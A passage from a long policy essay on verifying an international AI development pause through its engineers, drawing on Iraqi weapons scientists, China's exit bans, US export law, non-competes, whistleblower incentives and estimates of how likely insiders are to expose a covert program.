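According to the Iraq Survey Group, he said that Kamil approved hiding the cache in 1991, that Saddam's son Qusay confirmed the order in 1992, and that nobody contacted him about it again. A former colleague doubted that anyone had given such an order, and al-Sa'di said that scientists who kept nuclear material at home were acting on their own. The Iraq Survey Group couldn't show that the government still knew about the cache, let alone planned to use it.

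In 2002, Obeidi could truthfully have told an inspector that Iraq was not enriching uranium, but a question about whether he still had the blueprints would have put him in serious danger. Interviewers therefore need to ask separately about current work and old files, because a scientist who truthfully denies current work may still lie about the files. The blueprints had also stayed much more intact than the team that could use them.

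However, hidden files are weak evidence of a secret program. In early 2003 inspectors found many documents about Iraq's old work on laser enrichment at another scientist's home. The IAEA studied them and saw no reason to change its conclusions.

### Why true denials failed

In 2007, UNMOVIC judged that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate, though few governments had believed those declarations before the invasion. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, written by a former IAEA analyst, calls the decision to ignore the inspectors a fatal mistake.

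Iraq had earned much of the distrust. It hid its biological weapons program until 1995, and it did prohibited work on missiles while inspectors were away between 1999 and 2002. Its 2002 declaration still gave an incomplete account of where it had destroyed biological agents, which Iraqi scientists admitted only in 2004. But the distrust left Iraq with no convincing way to show that it had stopped, and UNMOVIC calls proving the negative "a mission impossible" in many cases.

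The scientists' denials could not help inspectors much, because the scientists would have said the same thing if a program had existed. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance of a secret program. Every scientist will deny it if there is none, and a share *d* will deny it even if there is one. After *n* independent denials, the chance of a program is *dⁿ*/(1 + *dⁿ*). If *d* is 95% with a minder present and 60% abroad with the family safe (both figures are invented for illustration), one denial in front of a minder lowers the chance from 50% to 49%, while one denial abroad lowers it to 37.5%. Inspectors would need ten supervised denials to learn as much as they would from one made abroad. They would need even more if the scientists coordinated their answers, which is likely if they have the same boss and the same fears.

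Even with a safe place to talk, well-placed insiders could have been sincerely wrong. Huwaysh suspected that Saddam was restarting the nuclear program around 2000. He had seen Saddam take a new interest in the nuclear scientists, and two veterans of the old program had asked him to help buy precision machine tools for a project they wouldn't describe. Employees who chose the machines told the Iraq Survey Group that the tools were cheap, fragile and meant for an ordinary workshop. If inspectors had flown Huwaysh and his family to Cyprus in 2002 and questioned him there, he might have reported a bomb program that didn't exist.

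Proposals to verify a pause by interviewing AI researchers would face both problems, though researchers in a free country would have less to fear from answering honestly. A government that really had stopped would benefit from letting its researchers be interviewed abroad early and from keeping records of whatever it shut down or destroyed, neither of which Iraq did in time.

### After the invasion

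The invasion removed the government that had employed the scientists and forbidden them to leave. The Washington Times (2003) described them that December as out of work. Coalition troops reportedly killed Khalid Sa'id, the former head of weapons design, when he drove through a roadblock in April 2003.

American forces detained and interrogated many others. By December only eight scientists were still in custody, according to officials at Iraq's Science Ministry. Salon's *Botched investigation* (2005) gives a figure of 105 for April 2005, but this includes officials as well as scientists. The figure comes from the CIA's final account of the weapons search. That account found that the Americans had often detained the wrong people and used inexperienced, poorly informed interrogators. Its author, Duelfer, thought that holding the remaining detainees no longer helped the search.

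Some key scientists fled to Syria, Sudan and elsewhere, and the head of the long-range missile program reportedly escaped to Iran, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq*. But Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* says the Iraq Survey Group's final update, in April 2005, mentions "no reports" that any government had succeeded in recruiting Iraqi weapons specialists. Either the story about Iran was wrong, or the missile chief went there but did not resume his old work.

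The United States announced a redirection program for Iraq's weapons scientists on December 18, 2003, almost nine months after the invasion. According to *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (Boucher, 2003), the program aimed to keep them from helping "countries of concern" and to employ them in rebuilding Iraq. An office in Baghdad would open two months later and spend $2 million over six months finding suitable projects, such as a desalination plant. Up to $20 million would follow.

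The delay was a bigger problem than the money. The State Department thought hundreds of people might be eligible, and by August 2004 it had identified 400 to 500. For 500 people, $22 million comes to $44,000 each, about twice the ISTC's average. It would be about half as much if the program had to cover the more than one thousand weapons-trained PhDs mentioned by the biological weapons expert Jonathan Tucker in Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*. In October 2004 an official said the program had "identified and engaged" the overwhelming majority of the relevant people. Three months later, UPI's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005) reported that about 120 were in new work, roughly a quarter of those identified.

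Scientists may also have been wary of the grants, because the government offering them had recently been detaining their colleagues. A State Department official told The Christian Science Monitor that "what we don't want are people to be afraid of our program." Such programs also struggle for support at home. Arms Control Today's *Securing WMD Expertise* argues that politicians prefer to fund the removal of dangerous materials because they can count the results.

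By April 2005 the Iraq Survey Group knew of only one scientist from the old weapons programs who had helped insurgents or terrorists. The redirection program had reached too few people to explain much of this. The group described the number of specialists who posed a concern as small and shrinking as their skills faded, but added that one or two people with the right skills could still make a big difference. The count of one covers only the first two years of a much longer conflict.

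Kerr notes multiple reports that Iraqis with general chemical or biological expertise were helping insurgents try to make weapons. The Iraq Survey Group did not link them to the old programs, so a list of former weapons scientists would probably have missed them. During a pause, a register of former frontier staff would likewise miss the many competent engineers who had never worked at a leading laboratory. A covert program that couldn't hire the best people could start with these engineers.

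## Can governments restrict where AI engineers work and travel?

Saddam Hussein kept Iraq's weapons scientists at home by forbidding them to resign or leave. Several governments now use milder restraints on AI and chip specialists. China requires some of them to get permission before they travel, and the United States can punish its citizens, wherever they live, for helping certain foreign projects. Parties to a pause could extend such rules to idled engineers.

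### China's exit bans

The start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company, according to Fortune (2026). The price was $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which cited three unnamed people. The two executives could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

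Both men had moved to Singapore and came under the ban after returning to China for a meeting. Other Chinese founders abroad may hesitate to accept a similar invitation.

In April China's planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus in a one-line statement that gave no reasons (OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026)). By September Manus was independent again under its founding team (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

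China has since published new exit rules, which took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4 of the official text, Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), lists three grounds for barring a citizen from leaving:

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the punishment |
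| Illegal activity abroad that harms national security or interests | A national ministry or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another national ministry | None stated |

Under Article 3, immigration authorities can also stop anyone who gives false documents or makes false statements. An AI engineer would most likely fall under the last ground in the table, the only one of the three without a time limit. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can withhold both if providing them might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

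*出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese export-control center CISTEC, concludes that China's new rules give a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders. A law in force since 2013 already let ministries bar people from leaving if they might endanger national security. China's internet regulator says the new rules are not meant for ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). However, the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security crimes vaguely and that outsiders will learn how they use the rules only from actual cases.

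This text does not include the restrictions that affect most AI experts. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, but not usually by people in private firms (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*).

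On September 28 Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarizes the report, whose anonymous sources expected the government to add more people over time. The requirement is not a blanket ban, and nobody outside the government seems to know whether it covers every restricted employee's family (黃, *怕都跑去美國？*, 2026). In Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), an executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company said that he and other staff with access to secrets had been under travel limits for years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He said his family could travel and his children could still apply to study abroad.

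In *841 号令深度解读*, 宋 and 管 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, find no general requirement for exit approval in the new rules. If the reports are right, officials therefore require the approvals through private instructions. An engineer can't look up whether she will be on the list next year. During a pause, other parties would badly want to know whether China's pretraining researchers were still in China, but they couldn't look up who was on the list either.

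A longer list of controlled technologies would give officials more grounds for exit bans. On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The draft does not cover travel, but an engineer who passed a listed method to a foreign employer could be breaking an export rule, which is one of the published grounds for an exit ban.

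### What American law can already do

The United States has no comparable travel approvals for private AI staff. It mostly restricts the help people give to foreigners, and it has four main tools for this.

The most relevant precedent is a Commerce Department rule published on October 7, 2022. It requires "US persons" to get a license before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. The term covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as anyone in the United States. The requirement took effect five days after publication. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the rule meant. American toolmakers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work.

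Most people complied within days, although the government had arrested nobody. They faced up to twenty years in prison for willful violations, and many had careers, homes or family in the West. But a few had more to lose by leaving China, and a rule based on nationality stops applying to people who give up that nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule took effect, but by 2025 the company's annual report listed him as Chinese.

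The second tool is the deemed-export rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the rule treats this as an export to her home country, so the company may need a license first. The rule exempts permanent residents, published information and most basic research. It currently restricts little of the work in frontier laboratories because few training methods are on the control list. If a pause added them, companies would have to keep some foreign employees away from methods that those employees had helped invent. The rule would protect later discoveries but not what those employees already knew.

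Arms-traffic rules go further. An American who helps foreigners design or use military technology needs the State Department's approval, even if she works abroad and hands over no documents. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer on the B-2 stealth bomber, was sentenced to 32 years in prison in 2011, partly for helping China design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder to detect. But three former American intelligence and military personnel who had worked as hackers for a company in the United Arab Emirates avoided prosecution in 2021 by agreeing to pay about $1.7 million in total. Their case is closer to an idled engineer's, because they took their skills abroad to work for a private employer. To use these rules against frontier training, the government would first have to classify it as military technology.

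The last tool is secrecy law. Ordinary classification mainly binds people who have agreed to keep government secrets, which few AI engineers have done. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private home. The act also forbids Americans to help foreign nuclear programs, directly or indirectly, without authorization. Congress could write a similar rule for frontier training, but thousands of private employees already know how to train large models, whereas nuclear secrecy began inside a government project.

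### Chip engineers in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan have tried to protect a private industry's know-how, so their laws are closer to what a pause would need. Since 2022, South Korean companies in strategic industries have been able to designate key specialists, use contracts to limit their moves to foreign competitors, and ask the government for information about their travel.

Courts still work slowly. An engineer who had designed advanced memory at SK hynix left in July 2022 after promising not to join a competitor for two years, but later joined the American company Micron. In early 2024, a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there, with a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he disobeyed. By then, less than five months of the two years remained. Taiwan's ruling against Liang Mong-song also came late, when Samsung had already learned most of what he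 could teach it.

Under laws Taiwan changed in 2022, people who work on designated core technologies with enough government funding need approval to visit mainland China, and the requirement can last three years after they leave the job. Stealing such technology for a foreign power carries up to twelve years in prison. The travel rule doesn't cover privately funded work, which includes a lot of chipmaking, so a similar rule for AI would miss nearly everyone at a frontier laboratory.

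### Contracts and paid leave

Employers can also restrict where their staff work through non-compete contracts, which forbid an employee to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used such contracts in Britain, with up to a year of paid leave for some senior researchers. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all non-competes since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 it has also rejected those signed in other states. Companies there can sue an engineer who takes secret files or uses trade secrets, but they usually can't stop her from changing jobs.

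A year's leave is useful to Google because AI moves quickly and the secrets a researcher knows become outdated. During a pause, those secrets would keep most of their value, and a non-party state might still want to hire her after the leave, even if her practical skill had faded somewhat.

The best evidence of what non-competes do comes from Michigan. In 1985 the state passed an antitrust law that repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, and made existing ones enforceable. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) uses patents to track inventors between employers. It compares Michigan with states that didn't enforce non-competes, before and after the change, and accounts for swings in the car industry.

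Michigan inventors moved between employers about 8% less, relative to inventors in the comparison states. The fall was steepest for inventors whose skills were specific to one company or who worked in a narrow technical field. Pretraining researchers fit that description well. They have few possible employers, so the threat of a lawsuit applies to most of the jobs they want. Patents are only a rough record of job changes, since they miss people who stop patenting after they move, but this would affect the comparison states too.

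*Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), a second study by Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming, found that after the change, more of the inventors who left Michigan moved to states that didn't enforce non-competes. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and had more influential patents. So enforcing non-competes kept some inventors in their jobs but pushed some of the best ones out of the state.

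In a pause, countries outside the agreement would be like the states that refused to enforce non-competes. If a non-compete kept an idled engineer from joining an advertising company in London but couldn't be enforced in Abu Dhabi, Abu Dhabi would become relatively more attractive. Governments could avoid this by suspending non-competes for permitted work during a pause and restricting only moves to frontier projects. The Michigan inventors could move without a visa or a new language, so the effect would probably be weaker across a national border.

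Non-competes can also make engineers lose their know-how faster. Marx interviewed inventors in the American speech-recognition industry for *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011) and found that people with non-competes often left their technical field when they changed jobs, to avoid a lawsuit. This would help a government that wanted frontier skills to fade, but it would make it harder for a government to hire the inspectors it needed.

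### The duty not to assist

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft relies on a rule closer to the American controls than to China's exit approvals. It calls for "do-not-assist" obligations, under which each party would make it illegal for its people and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. An engineer could still move to a non-party state, but joining a frontier project there would be a crime.

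The team wants people who do this to know that they risk arrest. It would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from visiting rogue states, as the US government already does with employees of some research institutions. It doesn't propose a general ban on leaving.

The duty would reach several cases that an exit ban misses, including engineers who advise a foreign laboratory by video without leaving Seattle, and investors and companies that supplied a cluster. But an exit ban is easier to enforce. A border officer needs only a list of names, whereas a prosecutor enforcing the duty has to prove what an engineer told her new colleagues, and she might have taught them a technique that was banned in one setting and permitted in another.

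### The right to leave

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, repeats the right in Article 12 but allows limits that are set by law and necessary for purposes such as national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the new Chinese rules violate the right to leave because they let officials bar people arbitrarily.

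Article 12 doesn't let a government stop an engineer from leaving solely because of what she knows. The UN committee that interprets the covenant wrote in 1999 that a state may not keep someone from leaving merely because she holds state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006). Bartik had worked for a Russian maker of rockets and spacecraft. After he resigned, he wanted to visit his sick father in Germany, but Russia refused him a passport because of the secrets he had known. The court ruled for him, observing that a ban on private travel did little to protect secrets he could have passed on without going abroad.

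That argument is stronger today because an engineer can explain a training method from home. It's weaker for team skill, which is hard to send in a message, and a government could argue that a frontier project in a non-party state needs her there in person. Even so, keeping 5,000 people inside their countries for a decade would probably break the covenant, since a less severe rule was available.

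The duty not to assist is such a rule. Courts would also find it easier to accept a ban on travel to a few named places. Since 2017, for example, Americans have needed special permission to use their passports for travel to North Korea. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing agents abroad. But he had announced what he was doing, so an idled engineer who only might accept a dangerous job would have a much better case for keeping a passport.

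### Teaching and publishing

The words "teach" and "publish" would be the hardest to defend in American courts. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the secrecy law it had relied on was constitutional.

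In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that encryption code could be protected speech and that requiring a license to export it was an unconstitutional restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new decision. An AI researcher who wanted to post a more efficient training method would cite the case.

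Private instruction has less protection than public speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of those groups. Congress could probably forbid Americans to teach a named foreign laboratory to train frontier models, but it would have a much harder time forbidding a public lecture in Boston that also interested the laboratory.

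So courts are most likely to uphold the part of the duty that restricts hands-on help. That part would be worth having even on its own, because a paper can't convey an engineer's judgment or a team's skill. But a duty that covered only private help wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a method that made small training runs dangerous.

### Engineers beyond the reach of the courts

A state outside the pause would have little reason to hand over an engineer it had just recruited. Extradition usually requires a treaty, and the United States has none with China or the United Arab Emirates. The conduct also normally has to be a crime in both countries, and frontier training would by definition be legal in a state outside the pause.

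Extradition can be slow even between friendly states. Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, in October 2022 at America's request. American prosecutors accused him of training Chinese military pilots about a decade earlier, which he denied. Australia's government did not approve his extradition until December 2024, and he challenged the decision in court.

Citizenship creates another gap. If a third of the 5,000 idled engineers were not American citizens, as assumed earlier, about 1,700 people could leave the United States and soon no longer count as US persons. If India stayed outside the pause, an Indian engineer who went home would have no duty under Indian law to observe it. American prosecutors could still pursue her for stealing trade secrets before she left, but not for using her general skills in a new job. Countries in the pause could make it a crime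 for anyone who had worked on frontier training in their territory to assist prohibited training, whatever their nationality. Other countries might object, but a coalition that included both the United States and China could probably withstand the objections.

Such a coalition could also threaten engineers with arrest and frozen assets. Someone wanted in most rich countries couldn't safely visit her parents in Toronto or change planes in Frankfurt. Many of Anthropic's employees also hold most of their wealth in American shares, which a court could freeze. An engineer with $10 million in frozen shares would need a very large salary abroad to make up for losing them. These threats would work best on people with the longest careers at leading laboratories. A recent graduate with no shares and a family in a non-party state would have much less to lose.

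### Would restrictions drive people out early?

Bloomberg, as reported by InternetUA, suggested that China's approval requirements might force ambitious specialists to choose between staying for good and leaving early in their careers. Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026), a newsletter article about the Manus case, argued that Beijing didn't want to scare AI talent away by treating the founders too harshly. No published figures yet show how many Chinese engineers have left, or stayed abroad, because of the restrictions. The Michigan inventors are still the best evidence that people move to escape a restraint, though the one they faced was much milder.

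Early departures would be a serious loss for China, because a talented student who leaves at 22 may spend her whole career building models abroad. They would matter much less for a pause, because she doesn't yet know how to run a frontier training project and couldn't learn by working on one in any country that had joined the pause. Restrictions that drove students away but kept experienced engineers in the country would contain most of the know-how that existed when the agreement was signed.

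The more dangerous departures would come between the first serious talk of restrictions and the day they took effect. The American chip rule gave people only five days, but one government could decide it alone. China published its exit rules 46 days before they applied. A treaty would take longer to negotiate, and its main terms would almost certainly leak. An experienced engineer who expected to lose both her work and her freedom to travel would have a good reason to leave while she still could, perhaps with several colleagues.

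A duty not to assist gives an engineer less reason to leave before the rules take effect than an exit ban does, because she would remain free to travel and the duty would still apply to her abroad. Parties could reduce that incentive further by applying the duty to work done after a date they announced at the start of negotiations, so that she would gain nothing by leaving early. They could also set an end date for each person's restrictions. An engineer who knows she can take any permitted job, visit her family and be free of the rules in five years has less reason to leave than one whose name may be on a secret list.

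## Would a secret program be noticed through the people it hires?

A duty not to assist prohibited research will deter engineers only if somebody is likely to notice when they break it. Inspectors can look for a covert program by tracking its chips or its people. If the program hired 150 experienced engineers, they would disappear from jobs and research communities where others knew them, and any of the 150 could later expose it.

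### Proposed checks

Scher and colleagues would track former frontier researchers' jobs, place auditors in former AI companies, and have American and Chinese officials interview people who once did restricted research or now work close to it. One version of the MIRI draft would also track researchers' whereabouts. This is far more intrusive, but an employment record can't show whether an engineer with a job at a hospital in Lyon actually works there.

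*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Five include protection for whistleblowers and four include interviews or other human intelligence, but only two would monitor researchers' employment, and Scher is the first author of both. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote the older one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and think governments with enough political will could have informants and interviews in place within a year.

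A register of jobs would produce many false alarms. If 5% to 20% of the 5,000 idled engineers stopped working, as estimated earlier, the register would list 250 to 1,000 people with no employer. Even if a covert program had hired another 150 and all of them appeared to be retired, they would make up only 13% to 38% of the people listed with no employer.

Interviews could help inspectors tell them apart. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, as Scher notes. But the MIRI draft would allow a researcher's home state to oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. If that state ran the covert program, its observer would discourage the researcher from speaking freely, much as minders did at interviews in Iraq.

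Auditors would learn more from ordinary contact with engineers. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and Scher offers them as a model. An auditor who had lunch with a former pretraining team every day would notice if four of its members left in the same month. The remaining members would also already know her if they ever had something to report.

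Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert programs. He proposes anonymous reporting, payments, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the payments on a U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state that ran a secret AI program would probably never pay a fine for the informant to share, so the coalition would have to promise a reward from its own budget. An engineer who already has $10 million might care more about safe passage for her parents than about the money.

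The MIRI draft would protect contractors, suppliers and officials as well as researchers. It would also cancel any secrecy contract that stopped them from reporting, and treat retaliation as a violation of the agreement. The broad coverage makes sense because a hidden cluster also needs builders, electricians and guards, who could report its location even if they didn't know what the machines were for.

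A tip also has to lead to an inspection, and the draft has a serious weakness at this step. A state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The refusal would presumably make the other more suspicious, but it would still have only the whistleblower's account.

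These checks also affect how many people would try to continue. Scher guesses that effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he says this depends on how credible enforcement is, so the guess partly assumes that the checks work.

Scher warns that governments could misuse such checks for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that they could leak secrets. He considers whistleblower programs among the least risky. A register of where 5,000 engineers live and travel would be much more dangerous, because a non-party state that obtained it could use it to recruit them.

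Suspicion can also drive people away. Under its China Initiative, the US Justice Department investigated many researchers with Chinese ties from 2018 to 2022. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, with concealing such ties, then dropped the case a year later. If inspectors treated Chinese-born engineers in the United States the same way during a pause, some would leave, perhaps for countries where no inspector could interview them.

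### Silence in the physics journals

Outsiders have sometimes detected a secret program because its scientists stopped publishing. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves. In early 1942, while serving in the air force near Voronezh, he searched the foreign journals in the city's university library for reactions to his discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists were no longer publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

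Flyorov was right, as American physicists had begun holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940. But Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941, so it is hard to say how much his letter added.

Flyorov could draw his conclusion because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics until the papers stopped. Frontier laboratories stopped publishing many of their most valuable methods years ago, and a pause would forbid such papers anyway, so silence about frontier training would be very weak evidence of a secret program. It would be slightly stronger evidence if particular people stopped publishing on permitted subjects. For example, six members of an old pretraining team might move to medical AI, publish for a year, and then all vanish from papers and conferences in the same spring. AI agents could search for such patterns across thousands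 of names every week, and Scher notes that the IAEA already collects scientific literature systematically for its nuclear inspections. But people might also fall silent because they had joined a trading firm or one of the many other permitted employers that publish almost nothing, so inspectors could use a sudden silence only to decide whom to interview first.

### A secret that tens of thousands kept

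The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterward greatly expanded the work the treaty banned. Much of this work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made civilian products. Biopreparat had perhaps 30,000 employees at its height, and the whole program may have had twice as many.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program but had little proof. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some prominent American scientists found plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant.

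In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described the program to British intelligence. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and added much more detail. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the same year that the program had existed.

The Soviet program had tens of thousands of employees, yet it hid its scale for about fifteen years. Many of them didn't know the purpose of their work, few could travel to the West, and the security services watched those who could. A covert AI program in an equally closed country would have far fewer people to watch. But no treaty had offered the Soviet scientists money, asylum for their families or regular meetings with a foreign inspector. Pasechnik's rank also mattered, since a laboratory technician might not have known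 enough to convince anyone.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose each of a secret program's *n* members has a probability *p* of exposing it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of exposure within three years is about 90% for a program with 150 people and about 53% for one with 50.

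The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated *p* in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) from three secrets that came out: the NSA's mass surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. For each, he calculated the yearly chance per person that would have given the secret a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. His lowest estimate, from the NSA case, is about 4 in a million.

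The Manhattan Project suggests a leak rate of about 0.1% per person per year, which is between 4 in a million and 0.5%. At least four people at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If the laboratory averaged about 2,000 technical staff for two years (a rough assumption), that is one spy for every 1,000 person-years. The American public knew nothing about the project until August 1945, but during a pause, a leak to a rival government would be enough to expose a secret program.

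| Yearly chance per person | Basis | 50 people, 3 years | 150 people, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | Grimes, NSA surveillance | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 0.0245% | Grimes, FBI forensic work | 4% | 10% |
| 0.1% | Spies at Los Alamos | 14% | 36% |
| 0.5% | Assumption for illustration | 53% | 90% |

Grimes's lowest figure is probably too low for an AI program, because nearly everyone in a team of 150 AI engineers would know what they were building. He counted 30,000 people in the NSA case, roughly the agency's whole staff, although most of them can't have known much about the surveillance. The Soviet biological program shows how much the choice of whom to count matters. If it averaged 20,000 people for fifteen years, one decisive defection works out at about 3 in a million per person per year, close to Grimes's figure. If only 300 of them knew the whole picture and ever traveled to the West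 (an invented number), the rate among those 300 was about 0.02% a year.

Grimes's work also has a bias in the opposite direction, because it covers only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did. The people who joined a covert program would also be the least likely to inform on it. More than 1,200 AI employees have asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown, but few of them would volunteer for secret work that broke an agreement.

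The formula's assumption of independence is also wrong, because members have the same leaders, fear the same police and often share the same beliefs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in the program would ever betray it, and a 50% chance that each member has a 1% yearly chance of doing so. The average yearly chance per member is still 0.5%, but the chance that 150 people expose the program within three years falls from 90% to about 49%. Hiring a thousand more people couldn't raise it above 50%. Members can also encourage one another to talk. If one engineer reaches safety with her family, her former colleagues learn that the offer of asylum is real.

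Estimates of the chance that someone exposes the same 150-person program run from 0.2% to 90%, so a government shouldn't sign a pause on the assumption that somebody will talk. It also shouldn't dismiss whistleblowers because of Grimes's lowest figure, which comes from people who had no promise of a reward or asylum. For an even chance of exposing the program within three years, *p* has to be about 0.15%, or one member in 650 each year. That is only 1.5 times the rough rate at Los Alamos, so good incentives might achieve it.

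Exposure also has to come early enough to matter. Even with *p* at 0.5%, a program with 150 people would have a 47% chance of going unnoticed for its first year.

### How long a covert program would need

*Plan A*, a list of open questions that the AI Futures Project published after its scenario of the same name, treats computing power as the main limit on covert programs. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a factor of about six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

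A reader commenting on the list quotes the group's separate estimate of how much computing power a covert program could hide. In that estimate, if China competently diverted chips starting a year before a deal, and the United States competently enforced its side, China would end up with 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (again an 80% range) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The reader gives the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which a member of the group says doesn't account for later detection.

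In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, with around half of them used for AI research. Legal research would have about 67 times as much computing power as a covert program with 1.5 million. If the group's rule holds that far, the covert program would be about 26 times slower, with an 80% range of 10 to 44 times. The group says it is substantially uncertain about covert programs and that its members had different intuitions.

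In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, was fairly confident that a covert program on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal programs. He argued that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare.

His argument depends on the legal projects continuing to advance, as they do in Plan A. Under a full pause they would stop, and a covert program with enough hidden chips could match them with one successful training run. With 150,000 H100s, less than 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, it could complete a run at the recent frontier in about two and a half months, though superintelligence might take it much longer.

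A single site with 150,000 H100s would also be hard to hide from satellites. It would need close to 200 megawatts of electricity, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Satellites may miss smaller sites, which also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. So as better methods reduce the computing power needed for dangerous training, satellites and informants both become less useful.

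A shortage of chips does give informants more time. At the Los Alamos rate of 0.1% per person per year, a program with 150 people has a 36% chance of exposure within three years and a 78% chance within ten. Over ten years, some employees will also quarrel with their managers, fall ill or want to go home, which could make exposure more likely.

### When a program needs fewer people

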